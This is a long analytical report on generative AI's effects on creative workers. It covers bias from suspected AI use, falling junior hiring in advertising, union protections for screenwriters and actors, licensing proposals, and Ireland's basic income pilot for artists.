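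Freelancers can also lose work if clients suspect them of using AI. In an experiment by Kadoma and colleagues, which Sarkar describes, participants were significantly less likely to hire freelancers they suspected. They suspected men more often than women, and people whose profiles suggested an East Asian identity more often than white Americans. Two illustrators who both work by hand may therefore benefit unequally, because clients believe one more readily than the other. Sarkar doesn't report how large the effect on hiring was.

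Professional judges may also favour work made without generative AI. Creative Bloq's *Replacing creative jobs with AI could have a hidden cost* reports that 27.6% of entries to the 2026 D&AD Awards, which honour design and advertising, declared some use of AI. Generative AI featured in 56.2% of these entries but only 44.7% of the winners among them. Entries that declared generative AI were therefore about 37% less likely to win than those that declared only other kinds.

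The judges may have marked these entries down for using generative AI, or the entries may have been worse. The figures also don't show how either group did compared with entries that declared no AI, which would be the most useful comparison for non-users.

### Do people pay for what they say they prefer?

In a 2026 report by Canva, 78% of consumers preferred human-made adverts, but 97% of marketing leaders used AI every day, according to The Next Web's *97% of marketers use AI daily*. Canva sells AI tools, so it had little reason to exaggerate consumers' dislike of AI, but some reason to exaggerate how much marketers use it.

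These figures are compatible because companies, not consumers, pay for adverts. A shampoo company has a reason to pay an illustrator more only if an AI-generated advert would sell less shampoo. Someone who dislikes the advert may still buy the shampoo because it is cheap. A preference for human work is more likely to affect an artist's income when the person who holds it also pays for the work.

Games are a better test, since players buy them directly. *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development* (2026) estimates that games that disclosed AI use grossed $660 million in total. Many players evidently bought these games despite the disclosure, or without noticing it. The paper's lead author co-founded a company that sells AI tools to game developers, but the paper includes some findings that don't favour the company.

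That total doesn't show whether the same games would have earned more without AI. Half of new games disclose AI use, but they may not account for half of sales. Roughly half of Steam releases earn almost nothing, and a few hundred games out of about 20,000 take most of the rewards. If most AI-labelled games were among the failures, their share of sales could be small.

A researcher could measure how much human origin is worth to buyers by offering them the same picture under different labels, for real money. Suppose 10 in 100 people buy a £20 print when they believe it is hand-drawn, and 8 in 100 when they believe it is AI-generated. The human label would have raised sales by 25%. If the AI-labelled print sold as well at £16 as the hand-drawn one did at £20, buyers would be paying about £4 extra for human origin. Opinion surveys, awards and game reviews can't give an equivalent figure.

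Many people who object to AI don't object to all of it. The music company Uppbeat surveyed 1,792 creative professionals in early 2026. Only 6.7% found fully AI-generated content acceptable, but almost 60% were happy to use AI assistance in their own work, according to Hypebot's *Where Artists Draw the Line On AI*. A video maker with these views might refuse to use an AI-generated soundtrack but gladly hire a composer who uses AI to clean up recordings. A composer who avoids AI completely would have no advantage with that client.

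### Blacklisting and false accusations

Using AI can end a working relationship. A scientific illustrator and concept artist told Jiang and colleagues that getting caught with AI art is "a death sentence" in any serious field, because art directors would blacklist the illustrator. Many of the respondents opposed AI, so this may not be true of illustration in general. But an illustrator with a few important clients may not want to risk losing them.

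The risk of losing work also gives AI users a reason to keep quiet, which makes clients more suspicious of everyone. Someone who discloses a generated background may lose a job to another AI user who says nothing. Punishing disclosure may therefore encourage people to hide their AI use more than it discourages them from using it.

Suspicion of AI use can also harm artists who don't use it. Sarkar reports that in 2024 a clothing company publicly accused one of its artists of selling it AI-generated work. After others accused the company of a witch hunt, it asked him for evidence that he had made the pictures by hand. It accepted the evidence, apologised and compensated him. An artist who hadn't kept his sketches might not have been able to clear his name.

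Keeping such evidence takes time. If an illustrator makes 100 pictures a year and spends 20 minutes on each one saving recordings and labelling sketches, she will do about 33 hours of extra unpaid work. She may also have to answer strangers who think they have spotted a sign of AI. One illustrator and designer told Jiang and colleagues that people online now look at art less to enjoy it and more to work out whether AI made it.

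### Does shaming AI users protect a privileged class?

Sarkar argues that people who shame AI users are often defending their own class, perhaps without realising it. Professional work brings income and status partly because few people can do it. AI lets people without an expensive education do some of that work. Professionals then distinguish AI-assisted work from proper work and treat the people who do it as frauds. Sarkar compares this to the sumptuary laws that kept commoners from wearing fine clothes once they could afford them, and to painters' scorn for early photography.

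This argument has some support. If AI helps weaker writers most, as it did in Doshi and Hauser's experiment, a ban deprives them of the most help. The Nebula rules don't allow a novelist writing in her second language to ask a language model to smooth out a clumsy passage. A well-educated native speaker needs that help less, and may have friends who can edit the passage for her.

The argument fits working artists less well, because they typically have no large income to defend. Sarkar's definition of class includes education and occupation as well as income, so a poor artist with a degree could still have some professional status to protect. But AI users aren't generally outsiders, since Hartley and colleagues found that high earners are more likely to use AI at work.

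Artists also have objections unrelated to status. Whatever her income, an artist can reasonably object to companies training models on her work without permission, just as a photographer can object when a magazine prints her picture without paying. Others fear for their livelihoods. 404 Media calls the Comic-Con ban a small victory for working artists while film and game studios are using AI to save money.

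Sarkar accepts that many criticisms of AI are valid and warns against dismissing them as classist. Shaming AI users may be the only way some people can retaliate against powerful companies. An artist can act from both self-interest and principle, so showing that she benefits from a ban doesn't show that her objection to unpaid training data is insincere.

Sarkar's argument is more convincing when applied to shaming individuals than to objections to AI companies. An art director who blacklists a struggling illustrator for generating a background does nothing to compensate the artists whose pictures were used to train the model. If enough art directors did the same, demand for the model might fall, but the illustrator would lose work long before the AI company noticed.

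### Who can sell human origin?

A non-user usually has to charge more than a rival who uses AI if both are to earn the same hourly pay. If AI saves a share *s* of the hours and the rival passes the whole saving on to the client, the non-user's price has to be higher by *s* / (1 − *s*) of the rival's price.

| Hours that AI saves | Extra the non-user has to charge |
|---|---|
| 10% | 11% |
| 30% | 43% |
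| 50% | 100% |

The 10% row is close to the saving in the writing experiment described earlier, and the 30% row is close to what creative professionals told Adobe they saved. Many buyers might pay 11% more for human work, but far fewer would pay double.

Makers of physical objects are in a good position because image generators save them little time in making the object, and buyers can often see how it was made. A hand-pulled print or a carved bowl is hard to mistake for a digital picture. An illustrator and traditional printer told Jiang and colleagues that the spread of AI art had "just brought me more customers". Tattoo artists and ceramicists may benefit in the same way, although their rivals can still use AI for designs.

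Live performers don't need a certificate, since the audience can watch them work. A session musician who records alone at home has no such advantage, because listeners hear only the finished track.

Famous authors and illustrators can also market their work as human-made, because many of their buyers want work by them in particular. Someone might use AI to imitate a well-known novelist's style, but the imitation wouldn't have her name on the cover. Famous creators also have a public record of earlier work and a reputation to lose, which makes it easier to believe them when they say they didn't use AI.

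Anonymous commercial illustrators have the hardest time benefiting from working without AI. Few hotel guests ask who drew the icon on the lift door, so the hotel has little reason to pay more for a human artist. These illustrators can still appeal to clients whose customers care, such as picture-book publishers. Lower legal risk may also be a selling point. SFWA warns writers that using generative AI can cause copyright problems, and a company that wants exclusive rights to its mascot might pay for a human-made one even if its customers couldn't tell the difference.

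More workers may also be competing for AI-free jobs. May reports that the share of creatives who actively avoid AI rose from 3% to 8% in a year among those Envato surveyed, though a different mix of respondents could explain some of the increase. If the number of non-users grows faster than the number of buyers who want them, each non-user's advantage will shrink.

For most non-users, the advantage depends on how much of their income comes from buyers who want work made without AI. Suppose Marta earns 30% of her income from publishers that forbid AI. If they raise her fees by 20%, her total income rises by 6%. But if her packaging and menu clients, who provide the other 70%, give her 10% less work, she loses 7% of her original income and ends up 1% worse off.

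## Are beginners losing more than established artists?

Beginners are probably losing more openings than established artists, at least in salaried creative jobs. This seems to be mainly because employers are hiring fewer juniors, whether or not those juniors use AI. But the best payroll data cover AI-exposed occupations in general, and advertising is the only creative field with good figures of its own.

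### Two opposed predictions

AI might help beginners most because it supplies skills they lack and because they have fewer old habits to change. *Artificial Intelligence in Finance and the Early-Career Skills Shift* (2026) summarises research in which an AI assistant raised novices' productivity much more than experienced workers', partly by spreading the methods of stronger colleagues. In Doshi and Hauser's experiment, weaker writers gained most from AI's ideas. A junior designer can now ask a chatbot why her poster looks cluttered instead of waiting for the art director.

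The opposite prediction is that AI will do the small jobs through which people used to enter and learn the trade, such as cutting out backgrounds or making pictures for a shop's social media page. Several creatives told Adobe that they now do less social media work because some clients generate it themselves. Ji Han, a design lecturer, said that language models can "sometimes reach the level of a novice designer" but remain far behind experts, according to Dezeen.

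AI can make beginners more productive and still put some of them out of work. Suppose a studio needs 100 drafts a week and each junior makes 20, so it employs five. If AI lets each junior make 40, the studio needs only three, and the other two lose their jobs. If clients also doubled their orders to 200 drafts a week, the studio would still need all five.

Clients may well order more now that they can ask for many versions of an advert. Cowan reports in *Decision paralysis, lost conviction and no juniors* (2026) that, according to a creative head at the retailer Wayfair, nobody would previously have asked an art director for thirty slightly different adverts instead of one. But an experienced art director might use AI to generate the extra versions herself instead of giving the work to juniors. *Will AI Replace Juniors?* (2026) suggests that experienced employees could supervise AI tools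 instead of teams of juniors. It also suggests that whether AI replaces a junior depends more on her tasks than on her rank, so a junior who meets clients is harder to replace than one who only resizes their adverts.

### People training for creative work

The largest survey of people trying to enter creative work is Adobe's, from October 2025. Its 3,300 online respondents, 300 from each of 11 countries, were all actively training to move into a creative profession within two years.

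In Adobe's survey of 3,300 people, 77% of the Americans said generative AI was very or extremely important to their future careers. That figure probably comes from about 300 respondents. If they were a random sample, the true share would probably be between 72% and 82%. Elsewhere in the report, Adobe says the same people rated AI "essential", which is stronger than what they said.

Unlike the typical art-school graduate, most of these entrants come from other careers, and 56% have no formal creative education. Their most common current jobs include engineering and architecture, accounting, and business management. An accountant who keeps her salary while she learns design can wait for a good opening, but a 22-year-old with no income may not be able to.

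The survey measures what entrants expect, not whether AI helps them get hired. It would be much more informative to ask the same people in late 2027 whether they had found creative work and whether they used AI.

Adobe also estimates that about twelve million Americans are training for creative work, or 4.4% of those online. That would be about three times the number of current creative professionals and creative students combined. The estimate is sensitive to false answers because so few people qualified for the survey. If 2% of those who weren't training had said they were, perhaps to get into a paid survey, the estimate would be more than five million too high.

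But even a few million newcomers would make it harder to enter the field. AI can help an accountant make a decent logo, but it also helps thousands of other accountants do the same, and they may all apply for the same junior job.

### Fewer junior posts in advertising

The clearest figures on young creative workers come from the Institute of Practitioners in Advertising (IPA), which represents British agencies. IPA (2026) counted its members' staff on 1 September 2025 and compared the numbers with the previous year's.

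| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff aged 25 and under | 3,632 | 2,936 | −19.2% |
| All other staff | 23,155 | 22,027 | −4.9% |
| Open posts at all levels | 1,149 | 680 | −40.8% |

People aged 25 and under made up about 14% of agency staff in 2024 but accounted for 38% of the net fall in jobs. This could have happened without dismissals, because the group shrinks quickly when agencies stop replacing people who turn 26. Where agencies gave details, redundancies made up only 14.3% of departures.

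The share of agencies that employed graduate trainees or apprentices also fell, from 56% to 43.4%. Creative agencies were considerably less likely to employ them than media agencies, which plan and buy advertising space. Creative and other non-media agencies lost 14.3% of their staff, while media agencies grew by 2.4%. However, the figures for young staff cover all agency roles, including account managers as well as designers and copywriters.

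Causes other than AI are also plausible. The Media Leader's *Agency employment declines 6.8% as creative roles hollowed out* cites mergers among agency groups. It also notes that agency employment fell considerably after the early 1990s recession, the 2008 financial crisis and the pandemic, when generative AI could not have been responsible.

Only 8% of agencies told IPA that they had cut staff as a direct result of AI. This may understate its effect on beginners, because an agency that doesn't replace a junior who leaves may not count that as a cut. The figure also measures agencies, not jobs, so one large agency could account for many of the losses. In another sign that AI's role may be growing, 24% of agencies expected to cut staff because of it in the following year. The share was 30% among creative and other non-media agencies.

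The United States shows a similar decline. People aged 20 to 24 made up 10.5% of the advertising and public relations workforce in 2019 and 6.5% in 2024, according to Creative Boom's *D&AD has a stark message for creatives*. But almost three of those five years had passed when ChatGPT came out, and they included the pandemic.

### When the small jobs were the training

Fewer junior posts would matter less if beginners could learn the trade elsewhere. D&AD (2026), which runs the D&AD Awards, studied this problem in a report sponsored by Shutterstock Studios. The report drew on conversations with 197 creative leaders from 30 countries, including founders, creative directors, producers and lecturers.

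The report argues that juniors learned to judge what works by repeatedly producing layouts, first drafts and mock-ups. A junior who draws forty layouts for a cereal box and watches her art director reject thirty-nine learns about both packaging design and the director's preferences. If AI produces all forty, she may see only the layout that was chosen.

According to The Stable's account of D&AD's argument, entry-level jobs are disappearing and AI is taking over the repetitive tasks that remain. Juniors who do get hired could therefore get little practice.

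Cowan reports on interviews by the production company MikeTeevee with creative and marketing leaders at large brands, including Verizon, Intuit, O2 and the meal-kit company HelloFresh. James Hurst, an executive creative director at HelloFresh, said an expert may consider an AI-generated piece poor, while someone without experience thinks it is fantastic because they could never have made anything like it. Companies are trimming junior roles because AI does the work faster and more cheaply, but MikeTeevee concludes that these roles were already disappearing and AI has sped this up. Verizon's executive creative director asked where mid-level staff will come from if nobody can start at the bottom.

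Both reports are better evidence of what senior people fear than of how juniors develop. D&AD's conversations took 82 hours in total, according to Creative Boom, or only about 25 minutes each. Neither report compares juniors who trained with AI to juniors who trained without it. Juniors could also learn some things faster with AI. A junior who can test forty layouts in an afternoon may get more feedback in a week than her predecessors got in a month, if someone senior has time to review the layouts.

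D&AD predicts that the juniors agencies didn't hire in 2025 will be missing as seniors in 2031, and that it is too late to prevent this gap. Agencies might fill some of it with freelancers or career switchers, or they might need fewer seniors. If a shortage develops, the few beginners who were hired could benefit, because agencies would have to compete for them.

### Payroll data on young workers

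No payroll study in this report covers young creative workers separately. The most detailed one, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), covers all occupations. It uses records from the American payroll company ADP on between 3.5 and 5 million employees a month, up to June 2026. It ranks occupations by exposure to AI and divides them into five groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two most exposed groups of jobs fell by about 11% between November 2022 and June 2026, while employment in the other three grew by about 10%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report a 19% gap, meaning that employment in the exposed jobs ended up 19% lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others. Experienced workers show no comparable gap.

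Employers created the gap between young and experienced workers mainly by hiring fewer young people, and British agencies may have done the same. The gap appeared in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks, but not in those where AI mostly assists them. Young workers lost ground in occupations that depend on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in those that depend on knowledge from practice. In design, textbook knowledge might include the rules of typography, and practical knowledge might include knowing which of those rules a particular client would like to see broken.

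Graphic designers, art directors, producers, and commercial and industrial designers are in the second most exposed group. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that, excluding computer occupations, young workers' employment in this group fell by about 16% relative to the least exposed group. The group also includes lawyers and hotel desk clerks, so this figure isn't specific to designers. Chandar (2026) lists writers, translators and proofreaders among the most exposed occupations but doesn't give separate employment figures for them either.

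The payroll records leave out freelancers and part-time employees, and include few firms with under ten staff. A beginner who used to draw icons for a three-person studio would not appear in them.

It is also uncertain how much of the gap AI caused. The fall in the most exposed jobs was steepest in the states that use AI most, which suggests AI played a part. But the gap shrinks when the researchers account for education, and some of the differences between occupations began before ChatGPT. In a national census survey, the gap between the most and least exposed young workers was only about 2%. In professional, information and financial services, however, the gap was roughly a fifth in both sources. Those sectors include advertising agencies, design firms, publishers and film companies, so this finding is somewhat more relevant to creative work.

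A similar decline has happened without generative AI. *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Meng and Chen, 2026) uses government data to compare the recent period with two earlier recessions and their aftermaths. It measures how much young workers' employment fell in exposed industries, relative to older workers and to other industries.

| Period | Relative fall for young workers in exposed industries |
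|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | About 15% |
| 2008–2009 recession and aftermath | About 18% |
| Recent period, to late 2025 | About 16% |

In the earlier periods, older workers in the exposed industries also lost jobs. This time they don't seem to have, which is what we would expect if AI were replacing beginners' tasks in particular. But Meng and Chen can't attribute the recent decline to AI, and their result from a second data source nearly disappears under a different method.

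Other studies have mixed results. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes research in which British firms highly exposed to AI slowed their hiring, particularly for junior positions. *Generative AI and the Reorganization of Labor Demand* (2026) cites a study in which junior employment fell relative to senior employment at firms that adopted AI. It also cites a study that found AI adoption was not the main cause of falling early-career employment in Denmark. AI probably explains part of the decline in the United States and Britain, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

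### Would learning AI get beginners hired?

Most job adverts for creative work don't ask applicants to use AI, which suggests that employers aren't rejecting beginners mainly for not using it. A lack of AI skills also wouldn't explain why agencies have 40% fewer open posts, because an agency that wanted juniors with those skills would advertise for them.

Suppose 100 graduates, half of whom use AI, compete for ten junior posts. At first AI makes no difference, so each group gets five posts and everyone has a 10% chance. The employer then cuts the posts to six and gives four to AI users. Users now have an 8% chance and non-users a 4% chance. A non-user who learned AI would roughly double her chance, but would still be worse off than before the cut. If everyone learned it, each would have a 6% chance.

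Some beginners could still miss out on a job because they don't use AI. In Adobe's survey of working creatives, those with one or two years' experience were the least likely to use AI daily. One brand designer told Adobe that knowing AI tools would be a plus on his CV and make it easier to get a job. He may be right, particularly if he applies to a larger company, but AI skills can't give every applicant an advantage once they all list them.

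The Bangladeshi freelancers in *Using the Tool That Replaces You* illustrate the limits of learning AI. Of the 11 in design and media, seven said AI was replacing human work, and six of those seven used it themselves. Several of the freelancers the paper quotes are in their mid-twenties, so these views come partly from people early in their careers.

An employer could separate the two causes by comparing AI users and non-users who apply for the same post with equally good portfolios. If the AI users got more interviews, beginners would be losing work because they don't use AI. If both groups got fewer interviews than similar applicants did in 2022, the lack of openings would be the larger problem, though both results could easily occur together.

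### Who can afford to wait for a first job?

A junior job pays people while they learn. Without one, they need another source of income, so fewer entry-level jobs would probably do the most harm to people whose families can't support them.

Suppose two graduates each need £1,200 a month to live. If finding a first job used to take three months and now takes a year, each needs £14,400 instead of £3,600. One graduate's parents pay, and she spends 40 hours a week on her portfolio. The other works in a supermarket and has ten hours a week left for hers. A portfolio that needs 400 hours takes the first graduate ten weeks and the second forty. An employer who sees both portfolios after ten weeks might reasonably conclude that the first graduate is more talented.

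Freelancing is a weaker alternative than it used to be. Clients on freelance marketplaces have cut back especially on short jobs, which are the easiest for beginners to get without contacts.

AI could also remove some obstacles for people without money. Someone who can't afford art school can ask a chatbot for criticism and use free software to make a short film that once needed a crew. The many people in Adobe's survey who have no formal creative education may be counting on this. But they still need money for rent and introductions to art directors. If AI makes competent portfolios common, employers may rely more on recommendations and unpaid experience, which favour people with family money.

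Apprenticeships are particularly valuable to poorer entrants because they combine wages with training. Yet the IPA estimates that agencies left more than 85% of the money they paid into Britain's Apprenticeship Levy unspent. Creative and other non-media agencies spent only 9% of theirs on apprentice training.

Cutting entry-level jobs could also make agencies less diverse. Among agencies that reported ethnicity, 45.5% of trainees and apprentices were non-white, compared with 12.7% of top executives. This hasn't happened so far, since the overall share of non-white staff rose from 23.9% to 25.5% in the year junior employment fell. Ethnicity is a poor measure of family wealth, though, so agencies could become more ethnically diverse while recruiting fewer people from poor families.

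### What protects established artists, and what doesn't

Established artists have advantages when work becomes scarce. A publisher who has worked with an illustrator for ten years knows that she meets deadlines and can revise a cover when the author dislikes it. A beginner with an equally good portfolio can't offer that assurance. Experienced artists also hear about jobs that nobody advertises.

Savings matter too. If two photographers each lose £500 a month to AI, one with £12,000 in the bank can cover the loss for two years, while one with £1,000 can cover it for two months. The photographer with less savings has less time to find new clients or learn new tools, and may have to take any job available. People who leave a profession can find it hard to return.

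Established artists are at risk too. Most of the professional artists who responded to Jiang and colleagues reported fewer opportunities. A good record on Upwork didn't clearly protect freelancers there. Reputation probably helps most when the client knows the artist personally or wants her particular style.

Surveys of professionals may also make established artists' losses look worse relative to beginners'. Surveys that require proof of a career exclude people who failed to start one. An illustrator can report losing a regular client, but a graduate who would have got that client's smaller jobs doesn't know they existed.

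Which group loses more also depends on whether one measures the loss in pounds or as a share of income. An established artist whose income falls from £40,000 to £32,000 has lost £8,000, or 20%. A beginner whose income falls from £6,000 to £3,000 has lost £3,000, or 50%. She may also lose experience that would have raised her income later.

Experienced creatives seem about as worried as beginners. Among American professionals surveyed by Adobe, 17% of those with ten or more years' experience strongly agreed that AI threatened their profession, compared with 22% of those with one or two years. But the most experienced were slightly less optimistic about their own careers (78% compared with 83%). Both differences could be due to chance because the groups were small.

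The most sceptical group in Adobe's survey, about a tenth of respondents across three countries, was also the oldest. Over half of the group said AI had been bad for their work. Since Adobe grouped people partly by their attitudes, this group was bound to give negative answers. But nearly half had at least ten years' experience, so being new to the trade doesn't explain the group's dislike of AI.

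Older commercial specialists may have the most to relearn. A photo retoucher might have spent twenty years becoming someone fashion magazines trust to cut out windblown hair. Once software does this in seconds, her speed is worth little, though she may still be better than most people at spotting a bad result. An employer might pay her to check the software's work, or pay a junior less to do it.

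Retraining also pays off less for people near the end of their careers. Suppose the retoucher gives up 300 hours of paid work at £30 an hour to learn new tools, and then earns £2,000 a year more than she would have otherwise. She recovers the £9,000 she gave up after four and a half years. That would be well worth it at 35, but if she is 62 and plans to retire at 66, she would lose £1,000 and would do better to keep the clients who still want her old skills.

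## What can be done for those who cannot or will not use AI?

A course in AI might help Marta compete with the rival who took her book cover. But it wouldn't help her with the packaging firm if she refuses to use AI on principle, or stop the café from making its own menus. Creative workers who lack access need money and time to learn, while those who refuse to use AI need contracts that let them refuse. When clients stop hiring anyone, the main remedies are licensing payments and income support. Income support has the best evidence, because Ireland tested it in a randomised trial.

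### Training and shared tools

Giving away subscriptions would solve only part of the problem, because an artist can lose more income to unpaid practice than the software costs. Some image generators are now free, so a public grant would probably do more good by paying artists for the hours they spend on a course.

Sharing equipment can also help. Ten illustrators could each put $150 toward a $1,500 graphics card and run an image model in their own studio. They would have to take turns, but their clients' unreleased drawings would stay in the studio.

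Employers sometimes pay for training through a union contract. American studios and networks fund a course for showrunners, the writers in charge of television series. Their 2026 agreement with the Writers Guild of America (WGA), the screenwriters' union, raises the annual funding from $250,000 to $275,000, according to the WGA. The course teaches management and budgeting rather than AI, but $275,000 could give about 220 artists a $240 AI subscription and $1,000 each for a week of practice.

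Funding for training doesn't guarantee that anyone gets trained. The IPA found that British advertising agencies left most of their apprenticeship money unspent. Counting the people who finish a course is a poor way to judge it. If more artists apply than there are places, a funder could instead choose among them by lottery and, a year later, compare the incomes of those who got a place with the incomes of those who didn't.

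Training can also add to the pressure to use AI. If an arts council trains every illustrator in a city to use AI, clients there have more reason to set fees and deadlines on the assumption that illustrators use it. The council can make the course voluntary, or let artists spend the grant on learning another skill, such as printmaking. That would remove the pressure from the council but not from clients.

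### The right to refuse

The best-known protection for people who refuse to use AI is in the American screenwriters' contract. The writers' guild went on strike on May 2, 2023 and reached a tentative deal with the studios on September 24. Generative AI was a major reason for the strike, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *AI Concerns of WGA and SAG-AFTRA*.

Under the 2023 terms, a company can't require a writer to use AI software such as ChatGPT for writing, according to WGA's *Artificial Intelligence*. A writer may choose to use it, but only if the company agrees and she follows its policies. A company can still make writers use AI software that checks for plagiarism or copyright infringement, according to the law firm McGuireWoods.

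The contract also protects writers' pay when the company uses AI. If a studio generates a screenplay and hires a writer to fix it, the studio has to tell her that the text came from AI. It must also treat her as the first writer, so it can't pay her only a rewrite fee. An illustrator who agrees to tidy up a generated mascot for £100 has no such protection. Under a similar rule, she would get the fee for designing a mascot.

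Minimum rates may matter as much as the AI clauses, since clients can pressure non-users by cutting fees without requiring AI. Most of the guild's minimums rise by 1.5% in the first year of the 2026 agreement and by 3% in each of the next three, or about 11% over the four years before inflation. A studio can't offer a screenwriter half the minimum because ChatGPT has supposedly made writing easy, as a client did to the freelance writer in Japan. It could still shorten her deadline or prefer a writer who volunteers to use AI.

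The 2026 negotiations kept all the 2023 protections and added a rule about training data. A company must now notify the guild if it licenses writers' work for training AI, and must discuss the licence if the guild asks. Under the agreement, WGA (2026), the rule applies only if the company gets paid, the licence goes to an unaffiliated business, and the resulting AI system is commercially available to the public. A studio that trained a private model on its own scripts would not have to give notice under this rule. The agreement commits the two sides to discuss "remuneration, if any", but doesn't promise writers a share of the money.

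None of this forces a studio to commission a script, but the contract does offer some protection against displacement. It requires certain series to employ two writers during production in addition to the showrunner, and from 2027 this will cover more streaming and pay-television series. Studios can't replace those two writers with a chatbot, although they can still make fewer of these series.

Actors have a different problem, since AI can copy their faces and voices. Under the 2023 film and television contract of the American actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, a producer generally needs a performer's consent to create and use a digital replica of her, and has to pay her for it. Unlike the screenwriters' clause, which protects people who don't want to use AI themselves, this protects people who don't want a producer to replicate them with it. An actor who refuses may still lose the part to someone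 who agrees to be replicated.

### Why freelancers rarely get these terms

Screenwriters often move from one job to the next, but studios usually hire them as employees, so their union can negotiate for them. Most freelance illustrators sell their work as independent businesses, and in many countries competition law can treat an agreement between such businesses on minimum fees as price-fixing. Illustrators who agreed to refuse any job under £300 might be breaking the law, even though each has far less power than her clients.

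Freelancers also have no single body to negotiate with. The screenwriters' guild bargains with an alliance that represents the major studios and hundreds of smaller companies, but no such alliance represents the cafés, packaging firms and small publishers that might need a picture. Few of the visual artists who responded to Jiang and colleagues belonged to a labour organisation.

An illustrator can add a clause to her contract saying that she won't use AI, but a client who dislikes the clause can hire someone else. Certifying her work as human-made helps only with buyers who care whether a person made it.

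Changing the law would reach more people. Researchers at Queen Mary University of London and two other institutes worked with four unions to study 335 British freelance creative workers, according to the university's *Action needed to protect our creative future*. Their *CREAATIF Research Recommendations Report* calls on the government to work with unions and industry experts to draw up legislation on freelancers' employment rights, training and AI-specific risks.

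Stronger protection can hurt freelancers if it makes them too expensive for small clients. Suppose the law sets a minimum of £300 for a small illustration. A café with only £200 to spend will generate the picture with AI instead, and the illustrator loses a job she would have accepted. But a supermarket that offers £200 only because it knows AI is cheap may well pay the extra £100. The law could therefore exempt small clients or set a lower rate for them. The screenwriters' contract similarly sets lower minimums for low-budget films. In 2026, the minimum for replacing essentially a whole screenplay is $57,500 on a high-budget film and $31,500 on a low-budget one.

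A right to refuse AI would probably burden clients less than a minimum fee would. The café might wait a few days longer for its picture, but it could still negotiate a price it can afford.

### What "Brave New World?" asks for

On January 29, 2026, five British organisations launched a joint report, *Brave New World? Justice for Creators in the Age of GenAI*. They were the Society of Authors, the Independent Society of Musicians, the performers' union Equity, and the associations of illustrators and photographers. Together they represent over 80,000 people, according to the law firm Wiggin's *AI and Copyright*. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* describes the report's aim as fairness rather than a rejection of technology, and the report doesn't call for a ban on AI.

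Its demands form the acronym CLEAR. The table uses the headings that Complete Music Update (2026) gives and Wiggin's account of the details.

| Demand | What it would involve |
|---|---|
| Consent first | Creators decide whether companies may train AI on their work |
| Licensing, not scraping | Each sector develops its own licences with unions and other representative bodies, and the law may set minimum standards |
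| Ethical use of training data | Training sets contain only lawfully licensed work |
| Accountability | Developers disclose their training data and give creators a simple way to check for their own work |
| Remuneration and rights | Creators share in the money that AI makes |

The report draws on evidence from more than 10,000 creators, but according to The Stage's *On the brink arts leaders ramp up warnings over AI use*, it combines separate surveys that the organisations ran between 2023 and 2025. Some of the figures are hard to take literally. Wiggin reports that 86% of authors said AI had already reduced their earnings, more than twice the share of novelists who told Cambridge researchers the same. And 99% of creators said companies had scraped their work without consent, although most can't check, which is one reason they want developers to disclose their data.

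The case for consent doesn't depend on these figures. If a company should ask an illustrator before it uses her pictures, it should do so even if she has lost no income.

It also matters whether the creator or the company has to act. The British government has considered letting companies train on copyrighted work unless its owner opts out. University of Cambridge experts argued in a 2025 report that this would be unfair to up-and-coming creators, who lack the skills and resources to meet the legal requirements. An established musician may have a publisher to do the paperwork, but a beginner with 500 drawings on several websites would have to opt out herself, and might not know that she needed to. Under the CLEAR demands, the company would have to approach her instead.

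Requiring artists' consent before AI is trained on their work might persuade some of those who refuse AI to use it, but it would do less to prevent displacement. If Marta refuses consent but enough other illustrators give it, the café can still use AI to generate its menu.

### Who would get the licence money?

Companies have already begun to sign licences. Spotify and Universal Music Group have agreed terms for a tool that lets fans cover and remix songs, according to MediaWrites' *Sound check the future of music*. The terms are not public, so it is hard to tell how much money will reach individual musicians.

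The money may go mostly to people who are already successful. Wolters Kluwer's *Report on a roundtable on music, generative AI, and copyright* describes a London discussion where participants noted that successful attempts to get musicians paid and credited focus almost exclusively on major labels and featured artists. Session musicians are often left out, even though AI companies may train on their playing too.

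Suppose an AI company pays £1 million a year to license pictures by 10,000 illustrators. If they share it equally, each gets £100. If it pays by the picture and the 500 most prolific illustrators made half of the pictures, those 500 get £1,000 each on average and the other 9,500 get about £53. A graduate who hasn't published anything gets nothing, although AI may have taken the small jobs she would have started with. Under either method, most of the illustrators get far too little to replace one lost £600 commission.

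According to Wiggin, "Brave New World?" warns that powerful intermediaries could negotiate opaque deals and keep most of the revenue, so it suggests that the law may have to set minimum standards. Unions could then insist on a share for session musicians.

Another option is to pay some of the money into a common fund. A briefing from the University of Liverpool proposes an AI royalty fund for music, run by a trust that would prioritise support for creators. Such a fund could give grants for new work or help people in need, so beginners could benefit without a back catalogue. The briefing also proposes two licences, one for AI services that train on copyrighted music and one for businesses that use AI-generated music. The second would make generated music a little more expensive each time a business used it. An extra £2 for a background track won't lead a hotel to hire a pianist instead, but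 a large enough fee might lead a film company to hire an inexpensive composer rather than use a generated score.

### Ireland's basic income for artists

Income support doesn't depend on how often an AI company used someone's work. From August 2022 to February 2026, Ireland paid €325 a week to 2,000 artists and other arts workers. *Update on Ireland's Basic Income for the Arts* (Baker, 2026) reports that the government chose them at random from about 8,000 eligible applicants and followed a control group of about 1,000.

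Artists who received the basic income earned over €500 a month more from art than the control group and about €280 less from other work, according to the Irish government's *Basic Income for the Arts pilot produced over €100 million*. They also received €100 less in welfare payments, so they were about €120 a month better off before counting the basic income itself. The Irish government's *Arts sector gathers to discuss status of the artist in Ireland* reports that after the first year, they were spending eight more hours a week on their art and investing €550 more a month in it. An artist could use that time and money to learn AI, or to get better at work that AI does badly.

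The government's claim that society got back €1.39 for every euro warrants more caution. The pilot cost about €72 million after tax and welfare savings, and its estimated benefits were about €100 million.

| Estimated benefit, 2023–2025 | Value |
|---|---|
| Better psychological wellbeing | €79.9 million |
| Cultural value for audiences | €16.9 million |
| Extra earnings from art, minus lost earnings from other work | €2.6 million |
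| Tax on additional income | €0.9 million |

Four-fifths of the benefit is the value economists put on artists' improved wellbeing. Without it, each euro would have returned about 28 cents, so the pilot did not pay for itself in money. Reduced anxiety is still a real benefit, and the scheme was partly meant to provide it.

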